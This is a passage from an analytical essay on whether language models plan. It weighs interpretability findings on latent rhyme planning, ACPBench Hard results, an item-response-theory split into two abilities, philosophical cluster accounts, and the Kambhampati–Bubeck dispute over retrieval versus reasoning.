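This suggests that the information at that token has little effect on the choice of animal. It doesn't rule out a decision stored elsewhere, since the model could still use the rest of the original prompt. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might be involved, but they still doubt that there was any planning, partly because the models wrote things like "a small, curious fox", a description that could fit many animals.

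Part of the dispute is about which findings deserve the word "planning". Hanna and Ameisen note that Pal and colleagues also decoded future tokens but didn't call this planning. Pal's group and Dong's could agree about everything in the activations and differ only in what they call it. An earlier version of Hanna and Ameisen's paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, describes its own definition as "stringent", and someone could prefer a looser one without being wrong about any model.

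The other question is whether the model uses the information a probe finds. If Dong's group thinks the activations at the end of the prompt determine the animal, and Hanna and Ameisen think they don't, at most one side is right. The patching experiment is evidence about whether those activations determine the animal, and it would be equally good evidence if everyone stopped using the word "planning".

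Hanna and Ameisen chose their definition because a looser one based on probes would count even the program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 as a planner. This is a good reason to want a separate word for the stricter finding, but it doesn't show that people who use "planning" for the looser finding are mistaken about what models do.

### Rhymes and blocks

Someone who has read about the rabbit might say that language models plan, while someone who has read about GPT-4 and Blocksworld might say that they can't. Stated without the word "plan", the first claim is that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represents a line's last word before it starts the line, and that this representation shapes the line. The second is that GPT-4, working alone, couldn't reliably put actions together into an executable sequence, especially when the names were unfamiliar. Both claims can be true, and the evidence for both is good.

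Maar and colleagues come close to saying this. They cite the skeptics' finding that models have limited ability to write out plans, and quote Kambhampati's argument about constant time per token. They reply that models may still do a simpler, heuristic kind of planning, as people do when they speak, and that rhyming doesn't require much more than that. They don't claim that a model that can prepare a rhyme can also solve planning tasks.

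The rhyme experiments refute the stronger claim that a model chooses every word without regard to later ones. People sometimes infer this from the fact that models produce one token at a time. The skeptics' argument from Blocksworld does not depend on that claim.

Agreement between optimists can be just as misleading. Suppose Rosa and Ben both say that models plan, Rosa because of the rabbit features and Ben because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 competition tasks. Rosa could believe that Gemini succeeds only by writing out thousands of tokens of trial and error, with little preparation inside any one forward pass. Ben could think that choosing a rhyme early has nothing to do with solving problems. If the rabbit features turned out to be an artifact of the method, only Rosa would lose her evidence. Their agreement is merely verbal because they accept the same sentence for unrelated reasons. The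 rabbit features shouldn't make anyone more confident in Gemini's ability to solve planning tasks unless something connects the two.

### Are they degrees of one ability?

An optimist might argue that the two cases are related, because in both a later requirement determines an earlier choice. The model writes "like a" because "rabbit" comes later, and a good Blocksworld solver stacks B on C first because A has to go on top of B. Perhaps rhyming is an easy case of the same ability, and models get better at the harder cases as they grow.

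Writing a rhyme does resemble a planning task, but a lack of foresight does less harm in rhyming. A model that reaches the end of a line unprepared can usually find some word that rhymes, as Gemma-2-2B did. In a planning task, an early mistake can make a later action impossible. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes the difficulty of Blocksworld to the need to keep track of a consistent state over many steps and to recover after a bad action, neither of which the rhyme experiments test.

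Latent planning doesn't look like a single ability, even within simple language tasks. Qwen-3 14B prepared for the word "accountant" but hardly at all for rhymes, and Gemma-2-2B planned some programs and improvised others. Hanna and Ameisen describe the result as "piecemeal planning abilities", in which a model learns to prepare for a common case if doing so improves its predictions enough. They did see a recurring pattern, in which features for the planned word activate features that choose the words before it. But a recurring pattern isn't a shared mechanism, and if planning ahead to choose an article doesn't carry over to rhyming, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to Blocksworld.

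Larger models do better both at preparing for later words and at solving planning tasks, but this is also weak evidence that the two abilities are connected, because larger models do better at most things, including many that are unrelated to each other. Testing for a connection would require comparing models of similar size and training to see whether those that prepare more for later words also solve more planning tasks.

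Some findings are closer to the process sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the line. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) studied tasks that included finding paths, and found that models retain information about correct continuations that they don't use. These models represent more than one option, but to show that they plan in the process sense, researchers would also have to show that the models represent where each option leads and choose on that basis.

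Running the rabbit experiment on a planning task would give the most direct evidence for a link. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A model that has just unstacked C can put it on the table or stack it on B. Both moves are legal, but stacking C on B is a mistake because the model will have to pick up B later. Researchers could look for a representation of picking up B when the model decides what to do with C. If suppressing that representation made the model stack C on B, a representation of a later action would be shaping an earlier one. Researchers would need a feature for picking up B, not just for B, since the block's name is already in the prompt.

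This would establish latent planning in Blocksworld, but the mechanism might still be separate from the one for rhymes. To show that both tasks rely on a single ability, researchers would have to find components that both use, and show that disabling them hurts performance on both more than on other tasks of similar difficulty. The optimist's reply would also become much more plausible if training a model to prepare for later words made it better at Blocksworld, and an equal amount of other training didn't.

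*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses probes to look for facts about the current state inside models trained to solve planning tasks. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, a successful probe would be only a first step, because researchers would still have to show that the model uses those facts to choose its actions.

Hanna and Ameisen kept to simple tasks because Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters struggle with complex planning. Only the developers can examine the activations of most models that do well on competition tasks.

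## Planning as a graded cluster of abilities

If even preparing for a later word comes in pieces, planning in the wider sense may do so too. Perhaps, then, people should stop asking whether a model plans and measure the separate abilities that planning draws on. A reasonable list would include

- knowing which actions apply in a given state
- predicting what an action will change
- judging whether a goal is reachable
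- finding intermediate steps that every plan needs
- checking a plan for errors
- revising a plan that fails
- recognizing that no plan exists.

The result is seven scores instead of a yes or no. An optimist could point to the high scores and a skeptic to the low ones, and both could be right.

People who call planning a matter of degree may mean that a model can have more or fewer of the abilities, or that it can have each ability to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose one model answers 95% of questions correctly for four of the abilities and 5% for the other three, while another answers 56% correctly for each of the seven. Their averages are almost identical, so "it half plans" could describe either model. But someone who relies on the first model needs to know which three abilities it practically lacks, while someone who relies on the second should expect mistakes in all seven.

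### Cluster concepts and clusters in nature

Philosophers have made similar proposals about words that resist definition. *The Definition of Art*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes cluster accounts, which list properties that count toward something's being art. Berys Gaut's list has ten, including expressing emotion, being original and requiring great skill. No single property is necessary, but having all ten is enough, as is having some smaller selection of them.

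Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, applied the idea to whether language models understand language. The fallacy is to assume that a word like "understanding" names one thing when it covers many related ones. A person can show that they understand "door" by using it correctly in sentences, by pointing to a door, or by opening one when somebody carrying a heavy box shouts "door!" Sahlgren and Carlsson accused critics of language models of this fallacy, but optimists can commit it too. Someone who sees a valid plan and concludes without qualification that the model can plan has also assumed that planning is one thing.

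Critics of the cluster account of art object that it is really a definition, because one could list every sufficient combination of properties and join them with "or". This objection matters little for planning, since nobody in the debate needs the word to be indefinable, and seven abilities allow only 127 combinations. A more serious problem is that an incomplete list needs some principle for extending it. We would need one to decide, for example, whether the list for planning should include estimating costs or coping with actions whose results are uncertain.

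The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds suggests that a feature belongs on the list if the mechanism behind the other features tends to produce it as well. *Natural Kindness* (Slater, 2014) quotes Boyd's view that in many scientifically important kinds the unity of the properties is "mainly causal rather than conceptual". Boyd calls such kinds homeostatic property clusters. For example, most tigers have stripes and four legs, but a three-legged white tiger is still a tiger. The usual features occur together because tigers share an ancestry and a way of developing, not because anyone defined "tiger" that way.

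A classical planner has a mechanism of this sort, which accounts for nearly all the abilities on the list. It uses stored preconditions and effects to determine which actions apply and what they change. Given enough time, it can search through states until it finds the goal or runs out of new ones, and so establish whether the goal is reachable. It can check a plan by running through it, and revise one by searching again from the point of failure.

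Slater thinks Boyd asks for too much in requiring a mechanism that keeps a cluster's properties together. An up quark's charge, spin and mass always occur together, but there may be no mechanism that makes them do so. On Slater's account, a cluster is useful for prediction because it is stable. Researchers can therefore test whether planning abilities cluster in language models without first finding a shared component inside a model. They can measure the abilities in many models and check whether models that are better at one tend to be better at the others.

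### Eight questions about a planning task

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, tested seven planning skills with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. But a real planner has to produce the applicable actions itself rather than pick from four options, so *ACPBench Hard* (2025), by the same group, used open-ended questions. It also added an eighth skill, choosing the next action. It has 10 questions for each skill in each of 13 domains, or 1,040 altogether.

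The table shows how each skill applies to the two-block task introduced at the start, in which A is on B and the goal is to have B on A. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o and o1-preview correctly answered the benchmark's own questions.

| Skill | Question | A correct answer for the two blocks | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | What are all the actions possible now? | Unstack A from B | 25% | 44% |
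| Progression | What does a given action change? | Unstacking A makes "holding A" and "B clear" true, and "A on B", "A clear" and "hand empty" false | 78% | 89% |
| Reachability | Which fact can never become true? | B on B | 32% | 66% |
| Action reachability | Which action can never become possible? | Stack B on B | 1% | 12% |
| Validation | Which action in a faulty plan is the first to fail? | In "pick up B, stack B on A", the first | 62% | 26% |
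| Justification | Which one or two actions can a plan do without? | Picking A up from the table and putting it straight back | 54% | 46% |
| Landmarks | Which fact must become true in every plan? | Holding A | 29% | 56% |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Unstack A from B | 55% | 80% |

A landmark has to be a fact that is in neither the initial state nor the goal, or the question would be too easy. To check a proposed landmark, Kokel and colleagues use a classical planner to look for a plan that reaches the goal without ever making that fact true. If the planner proves that no such plan exists, the fact is a landmark.

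They tested 15 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and none was best at everything. Action reachability was the hardest skill. On those questions, o1-preview gave 16 correct answers. In nine of them, the answer was that no action was impossible, and in four it was that a block can't be stacked on, or unstacked from, itself.

Low scores don't always mean that a model lacks the skill a task is named for. In validation, 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by one, so it may often have found the faulty action and miscounted its position. In justification, Llama 3.1 405B sometimes produced a shorter valid plan but got no credit because it hadn't shortened the original only by deleting actions. In applicability, an incomplete list earned no credit, so a model that recognized each applicable action 90% of the time, independently, would list all eight actions in a set of eight only 43%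 of the time. The researchers also limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer, which is very little for a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1.

These uneven scores have two possible explanations. The questions might all test a single ability to plan, with some demanding more of it than others, just as some sums are harder than others for everyone. Or they might draw on different abilities, so that a model can improve at one group of questions without improving at the other.

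### One ability or two?

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations. They gave the 1,040 questions to models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, under three conditions. In the direct condition, the model answered immediately. In the chain-of-thought condition, it wrote out its reasoning first. In the scratchpad condition, it worked as an agent that could read and edit files and had to keep lists of states to explore, things it had already checked, dead ends and candidate answers.

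They analyzed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model under each condition as a test taker, and estimates every test taker's ability and every question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, test taker $i$ has a single ability $\theta_i$, question $j$ has a single difficulty $b_j$, and the probability of a correct answer is

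$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

If the ability equals the difficulty, the probability is 50%. It approaches 100% as the ability rises further above the difficulty.

With $K$ abilities, there are different ways to combine them. The additive model sums a test taker's abilities and subtracts one difficulty, $d_j$:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{ik} - d_j\right).$$

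The product model gives each question a separate difficulty for each ability, works out a separate chance of success for each, and multiplies them:

$$p_{ij} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \sigma(\theta_{ik} - b_{jk}).$$

Suppose a test taker has abilities of 3 and −1 and every difficulty is 0. The additive model predicts success with probability $\sigma(3 - 1) = \sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. The product model predicts $\sigma(3) \times \sigma(-1) \approx 0.95 \times 0.27 \approx 0.26$.

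If the stronger ability doubles to 6, the additive prediction rises to 0.99, but the product prediction rises only to about 0.27 and can't go higher while the weaker ability stays where it is. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other in the additive model, but not in the product model, because there both parts have to go well. If the product model fits the answers better, this suggests the two abilities are not substitutes.

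The table shows how well several versions fit. Prediction error is the average error on answers held back from the fitting, and AIC is a score that penalizes a model for each extra estimated quantity. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Prediction error | Correct predictions | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 |
| Two abilities, additive | 0.353 | 84.7% | 23,033 |
| Two abilities, product | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 |
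| Four abilities, product | 0.319 | 86.3% | 24,773 |

The product model with two abilities has the best AIC and predicts held-back answers clearly better than a model with one ability. A model with four abilities predicts them slightly better than the two-ability model, but Huang and colleagues judged the gain too small to justify the complexity.

They also cite BIC, another score that penalizes complexity, but it gives weaker support than it seems to. BIC adds a penalty of $\ln n$ for each estimated quantity, where $n$ is the sample size. The published figures imply $n = 9$, which matches the number of models in their original analysis. But each model took the test three times, making 27 test takers, and with $n = 27$ a single ability would have the better BIC. The case for two abilities therefore depends mostly on the held-back answers.

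The comparison with the additive model is also less informative than it seems. Because that model only adds the abilities up, it can't tell abilities of 3 and −1 from abilities of 1 and 1, or from a single ability of 2. It is really the one-ability model with more to estimate, so it's no surprise that it hardly did better. A fairer rival would give each question its own weights:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(a_{j1}\theta_{i1} + a_{j2}\theta_{i2} - d_j).$$

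This version would let one question depend almost entirely on one ability and another question on the other. It might fit the answers well while still letting strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other on questions that use both. So the results are decent evidence that more than one ability is involved, but weaker evidence that the abilities can't compensate for each other.

### What larger models and longer reasoning improved

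The fitting procedure doesn't name the abilities, so Huang and colleagues had to interpret them. Progression, validation and applicability were hard mainly because of their demands on one ability, which the researchers called operational reasoning. Reachability, action reachability and landmarks were hard mainly because of their demands on the other, which the researchers called structural enumeration because it involves surveying the possible states.

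The names "operational reasoning" and "structural enumeration" fit imperfectly. Choosing the next action sounds like surveying states, because it requires knowing which choice shortens the best route to the goal. But questions about it were slightly harder than average for operational reasoning and slightly easier than average for structural enumeration. Questions about applicability were harder than average for both.

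The two abilities responded very differently to the usual ways of improving a model. The table shows the estimated change in each ability per unit increase in the logarithm of model size, and under each of the other two conditions compared with answering directly.

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Chain of thought | +1.81 | −0.39 |
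| Scratchpad | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Larger models and models that reasoned for longer did much better at operational reasoning, but about the same or slightly worse at structural enumeration. This would be hard to explain if planning were a single ability.

In one of the scratchpad failures, the task had trucks, an airplane and several locations, and the model had to name an action that could never become possible. A correct answer was to unload the airplane at a location with no airport. The model instead named a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately. It had inferred which locations were airports from where the airplane was parked, without consulting the list of locations. It also wrote a reminder to check for other airports but didn't check.

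If the product model is correct, a larger language model can get many more reachability questions right without improving at structural enumeration. Suppose structural enumeration stays at 0 while operational reasoning rises from −1 to 3, and a question has a difficulty of 0 for both. Under the product model, the chance of a correct answer rises from 13% to 48%. A reader who rejects the product model could take the same scores as evidence that the language model got better at judging reachability.

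Very hard questions also make it difficult to see improvement. On the quarter of questions that required the most structural enumeration, Qwen3.5-27B answered about 5% correctly with a chain of thought and 1% with the scratchpad. When a model gets nearly every answer wrong, its score doesn't show whether it is slightly or far short of the required ability.

Huang and colleagues then tried to change one ability without changing the other. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, verified list of the facts that could become true, its score on reachability rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the task wrongly or missed some states. A doctored list that supported the wrong answer lowered the score well below its score with no list, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.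 The complete list raised the estimate for structural enumeration and had no clear effect on operational reasoning.

This experiment is better evidence for two separate abilities than the comparison of formulas, because the researchers intervened instead of relying on correlations. But it complicates their interpretation. Given a complete list of reachable facts, the model only had to name a fact that wasn't on it, and it still failed 30% of the time. The corresponding help with landmarks made no real difference, changing the score from 54% to 52%. Letting the model reflect on its failures and try again raised the landmark score to 65%.

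An analysis of the benchmark's eight kinds of question can identify only the abilities those questions call on, and none requires a model to revise a failed plan or to say whether the whole task is solvable. A task is unsolvable exactly when its goal is unreachable, so recognizing unsolvable tasks might depend on structural enumeration. Revising a plan might depend on a third ability.

### Would a profile end the dispute?

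Suppose a skeptic and an optimist accept every score in a model's profile. They may still disagree about whether the model plans, because the profile doesn't say how much each ability counts. Let $x_k$ be a model's score on ability $k$ and $w_k$ the weight that someone gives it. One could say that a model plans if

$$\sum_k w_k x_k \ge t,$$

but people would then have to agree on the weights and on the threshold $t$.

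Even whether GPT-4o or o1-preview is better at planning depends on how the skills are weighted. If all eight skills in ACPBench Hard count equally, o1-preview averages 52% and GPT-4o 42%. If validation counts for half the total and the other seven skills share the rest, GPT-4o gets 51% and o1-preview 41%.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, describe the same problem with "healthy". If Suzy has the better heart and Bill has the better joints, there may be several acceptable ways to combine heart and joint health, so on their account "healthier" can be vague as well as "healthy". Combining abilities is even harder if some have numerical scores and others only have a ranking. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses a theorem that no method of combining such measures can satisfy every constraint that seems plausible.

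In *Clusters without cluster concepts* (2022), an essay mainly about art, P. D. Magnus argues that studying how people use a word won't reveal the correct weights. Magnus thinks the features in a cluster have no fixed weights, though people tend to imagine a cluster concept as a network that adds up weighted features and gives the *Mona Lisa* a score of 0.99. Someone who appeals to originality in a dispute about art is arguing that originality ought to count, not reporting how much it already does. If "planning" works the same way, skeptics and optimists who propose different weights will only be continuing their argument.

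The objection is correct but less serious than it first appears. Two people who agree on the whole profile and argue only about weights are like astronomers who agree about Pluto's size and orbit but not about whether it is a planet. If they couldn't use the word "planning", they would have nothing left to disagree about, unless they wanted the weights for some further purpose, such as choosing a model for a job. They could then discuss directly which abilities the job requires. The profile therefore helps to show which part of the dispute is about the word, although it doesn't settle who is right about that part.

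A skeptic might also reject the claim that no single feature is necessary for planning. Kambhampati reserves the word "planning" for assembling knowledge into an executable plan, and none of the eight skills tested in ACPBench Hard is quite that. A model could do well on every question in the benchmark and still be unable to put a long plan together.

More importantly, Kambhampati's main question is how models reach their answers, and the profile contains only scores. Two models could have identical profiles even if one works out reachability by exploring states and the other relies on approximate retrieval. Kambhampati would say that only the first might be planning. One could add an entry to the profile for comparing alternative courses of action, as the process sense requires. But he and Sébastien Bubeck would probably then have a factual disagreement about how current models score on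 that entry. The cluster proposal locates that disagreement more precisely but doesn't resolve it.

Huang and colleagues also left out the models that matter most to the dispute. They tested nothing larger than 27 billion parameters, omitting GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 partly because of cost. They acknowledge that different abilities might emerge in larger models or with other training. An optimist could point out that o1-preview got about twice as many reachability and landmark questions right as GPT-4o did, which hints that training a model to reason can help with both.

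Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on competition tasks doesn't settle whether it is good at structural enumeration. Its unstack-and-rebuild strategy for Blocksworld, for instance, doesn't require surveying the possible states. Testing Gemini and its successors on the same 1,040 questions would be much more informative. If they were as weak at structural enumeration as the small models, skeptics could point to a specific deficiency. If they were strong at it, the flat line in the July 2026 results would look like a limit of small models.

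### Abilities that usually come together

When people hear that someone is good at planning, they infer that the person has related abilities. A person who can work out a complicated rail journey can usually tell which trains are running, notice that a connection is too tight, and find another route after a cancellation. Nobody has given people the questions in ACPBench Hard, so it isn't clear how closely these abilities go together in humans. But the inference works well enough in everyday life that we rarely spell it out.

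It is even safer for classical planners. Huang and colleagues note that modern planners combine reasoning about single actions with reasoning about the whole state space in one search. A planner couldn't choose a good next action without being able to determine which actions apply.

Language models can apparently do this. On ACPBench Hard, o1-preview picked a good next action 80% of the time but correctly listed the applicable actions only 44% of the time. Strict scoring explains part of the gap, but even with partial credit for incomplete lists, the model would have scored only 57% on applicability. It therefore probably didn't choose its next action by first listing all the options.

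The word "planning" can therefore mislead people even when they use it correctly. Suppose a shipping company hears that a model can plan, which is true in the outcome sense, and puts it in charge of deliveries. The company may assume that the model will also notice if a package can never reach its destination. That would be reasonable to assume of a human dispatcher or a classical planner, but a language model's producing a valid plan is weak evidence that it will notice impossible deliveries. The claim that language models can't plan misleads in the opposite direction. Someone who heard only that might be surprised that o1-preview correctly predicted the full effects of an action 89% of the time.

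In Boyd's terms, the mechanism that holds the cluster together in a classical planner may be missing from language models, or may hold only parts of it together. Huang and colleagues found that the eight abilities fell into two groups, with a similar pattern in all three families of models. By Slater's looser standard, each group might be stable enough to support predictions. A model that is good at predicting the effects of actions is probably also good at finding the first error in a plan, but neither ability is good evidence that it can tell which goals are unreachable.

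This may not remain true. Developers could train models on the questions that models now find difficult, or connect them to a classical planner that answers those questions. If future models became reliably good at both groups, "it can plan" would again be a safe summary, and the everyday inferences would work for language models too.

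## What the two sides still disagree about without the word

A profile of scores shows how well a model does each part of a planning task, but not how the model does it. This matters for the third premise of the argument that the dispute is merely verbal, which is that no disagreement remains once everyone knows which sense of "planning" is meant. We can test that premise with Chalmers's method of elimination, by barring "plan" and its common substitutes in this debate, "reason" and "think", and seeing whether particular researchers still contradict each other.

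### Three pairs of researchers

Without the word "plan", a "valid plan" can be called an executable sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In May 2026, Corrêa and colleagues claimed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had found such sequences for 245 of 360 new tasks, and Kambhampati has no reason to deny that. They also concluded that the model's ability is "not reducible to domain recall", because it did well even in domains it didn't recognize. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that most of the time models probably don't learn the algorithm behind a task, and more likely draw on an ever larger set of examples. Both claims could be true, since a model could recombine examples without recognizing where they came from. But they lead to different expectations about tasks whose structure resembles nothing in the training data.

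Settling that question would not end the dispute. If everyone agreed that Gemini had learned its unstack-and-rebuild recipe for Blocksworld from examples, Corrêa and colleagues would probably still say that it plans, and Kambhampati probably wouldn't. They would agree about what Gemini does, so this part of the dispute is about the word "plan".

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck told the magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. (OpenAI had actually published a summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model.) Without the barred words, he seems to mean that the model worked through a series of intermediate results and found the proof because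 of them.

Kambhampati doubts that language models work this way. Given their training, he thinks describing the steps first would be much harder for them than guessing the solution. He compares reasoning tokens to the words people mumble to jog their memory, where the choice of words hardly matters. He and Bubeck therefore disagree about what causes the answer, and no definition would settle that.

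The researchers who study latent planning are a different case, because Kambhampati could accept their results. For example, Hanna and Ameisen found that some Qwen-3 models prepare for "accountant" by writing "an". In their paper on intermediate tokens, Kambhampati and colleagues exempt research on how those tokens help the model from their criticism. They object only to the assumption that users can read the tokens as an account of how the model got its answer.

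| Pair | Verdict | Sentence they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Kambhampati and Corrêa and colleagues | Partly verbal | Gemini 3.1 Pro would do about as well on tasks whose structure is unlike anything in its training data |
| Kambhampati and Bubeck | Factual | The steps that a model writes before its answer are the steps that lead it to the answer |
| Kambhampati and Hanna and Ameisen | Wholly verbal | None |

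The third premise is therefore true of one pair and false of the other two.

### Stored examples or a procedure that carries over

Kambhampati places approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. The model need not have stored the answer. It puts together pieces that resemble its training data, and the text it has written so far affects which pieces come up. In a message quoted in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, Kambhampati writes that models "don't reliably learn any single underlying algorithm" and instead learn to approximate how an algorithm unfolds, over longer and longer stretches. For example, a model trained on many written-out searches may be good at producing the next line of a typical search, but may go wrong when a search runs longer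 than those in its training data.

The rival hypothesis is that models apply procedures that work the same way whatever the task is about. Millière and Buckner describe the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on particular contents and computations that don't. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, whereas the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" works for any P and Q. Checking an action's preconditions against the current state doesn't depend on particular contents either.

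The hypotheses make different predictions:

| | Recombining stored examples | Applying a general procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Larger tasks | Success drops sharply beyond the sizes common in training | Success declines at the rate that occasional slips would produce, or more slowly if the model catches them |
| Unfamiliar structure | Even small tasks become hard, although the prompt states all the rules | Small tasks stay about as easy as in familiar domains |
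| Errors | Many wrong steps would be right in a similar, familiar task | Wrong steps have little to do with familiar tasks |

These predictions are easiest to test on a model whose training data researchers control. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, including Kambhampati, trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard algorithm called A* had searched it, and the route.

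After training on 500,000 mazes without loops, the model found a valid route through 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind. There are more than $10^{90}$ such mazes, so it can't have been looking routes up. But it didn't solve any of 1,000 cave-like mazes with open areas and loops. A* works on both kinds, so the model had learned something narrower than A*.

The researchers also trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose search records were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long, then tested it on easier and harder ones. The last column of the table shows roughly the results we would expect if the model went wrong at a constant rate per token, with the rate chosen to match the result for mazes like those in training.

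| Length of the search record | Mazes solved | Expected at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 92% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, as in training | 67.8% | 68% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 52% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 47% |

The model did worse than expected on mazes outside its training range, both harder and easier. This fits what Kambhampati calls an "inference horizon", a limit that training sets on how far a model can follow steps. The result is good evidence for his hypothesis about this model, but much weaker evidence about Gemini, which has trained on an enormous variety of material.

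Other small models have learned general procedures. Millière and Buckner describe one that learned to follow chains of variable assignments in simple programs, such as a = 5, b = a, c = b. It first used shallow shortcuts but later learned a mechanism that worked regardless of the names and values. They also cite evidence that language models can contain a general mechanism for judging syllogisms, and that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the conclusion is unbelievable.

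Error patterns are hard to interpret. If a model says that one kilogram of metal weighs the same as two kilograms of feathers, it has probably reproduced the answer to the familiar riddle about equal weights. But people are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and they can still follow rules. Such an error shows that familiar material influenced the answer, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a general procedure. The same model may use a general procedure on some tasks and rely on familiar material on others, in which case the two sides disagree about how often it does each.

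### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Apple, presents the best-known evidence that models fail as tasks grow. The group tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

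On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored about zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model failed, the model began to produce fewer reasoning tokens, even though it was well below its token limit.

According to Marcus, Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk puzzles, which take 127 moves, and almost none of the eight-disk ones, which take 255. If a model makes errors at a constant rate per move and completes 127 moves correctly 75% of the time, it should complete 255 correctly about 56% of the time. So occasional errors don't explain the drop, but an inference horizon might.

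In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. The clearest error was in River Crossing, a puzzle about getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted every answer at those sizes as a failure. This invalidates the scores for those sizes, though not for smaller ones.

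Lawsen's explanation for the Tower of Hanoi is less convincing. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and the models failed well before that. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short. When someone else reran the puzzle, one model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Cutting answers short could also explain the falling number of reasoning tokens, but nobody has shown that it explains most of the failures.

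Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran only a few trials. More importantly, approximate retrieval predicts this success, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the internet.

One result from Shojaee and colleagues looks worse for the optimists. They gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so that, as Iman Mirzadeh put it to Marcus, "all it has to do is follow the steps", and the models did no better. We might expect the algorithm to help a model that could apply general procedures. But a model that already knew the algorithm would gain nothing from reading it again, and could still fail by losing track over hundreds of moves. The experiment would be more informative with an algorithm the models had never seen.

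Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. The magazine reported no figures for this, but other results make it plausible. In late 2026, for example, the best models had a perfect record on sliding puzzles that need up to 60 moves. Kambhampati agrees that newer models can solve longer problems, though progress has been uneven. He and Bubeck could settle much of this by rerunning the Apple puzzles on current models, leaving out the impossible ones.

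### What "retrieval" excludes

A skeptic who says that models only retrieve may be using a word as ambiguous as "planning". If we also bar "retrieval", the skeptic could be making any of at least three claims.

The narrowest claim is that the model has stored the answer and looks it up. Millière and Buckner compare this to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Blockhead holds conversations by searching a database of every possible exchange. Language models don't work this way. They memorize some passages word for word, but they also write much that isn't in their training data, and their capacity to memorize is limited.

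A second claim is that models interpolate, meaning they succeed on tasks close enough to their training examples and fail on others. This is probably closest to what Kambhampati means, and experiments can test it.

The broadest claim is that models use what they learned in training. This is true of anything that learns, including people, so it rules nothing out. A skeptic can end up making this claim without noticing, by saying whenever a model solves an unfamiliar task that something in the training data must have been similar enough. To avoid this, researchers have to decide how to measure similarity before they see the results. The second claim then predicts that success will fall as tasks become less similar to the training data, even if they are no harder for a classical planner.

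The difference between these claims matters because the narrowest one is false of the OpenAI models behind two recent proofs. OpenAI's model can't have looked up its solution to the unit distance problem, because nobody had solved it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. The company published a version of that proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

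The second claim can still be true if the proofs combine known techniques in ways that resemble other proofs. But with ten options at each of 50 steps, there are $10^{50}$ sequences, far too many to try blindly, and nearly all are useless. Something in the model must favor the few that work. Kambhampati says that models are "stitching together" a plausible result, but that leaves unexplained how they choose what to stitch. His own 2024 essay defined planning as assembling knowledge into something whose parts work together, and a correct new proof is a clear example of that in mathematics.

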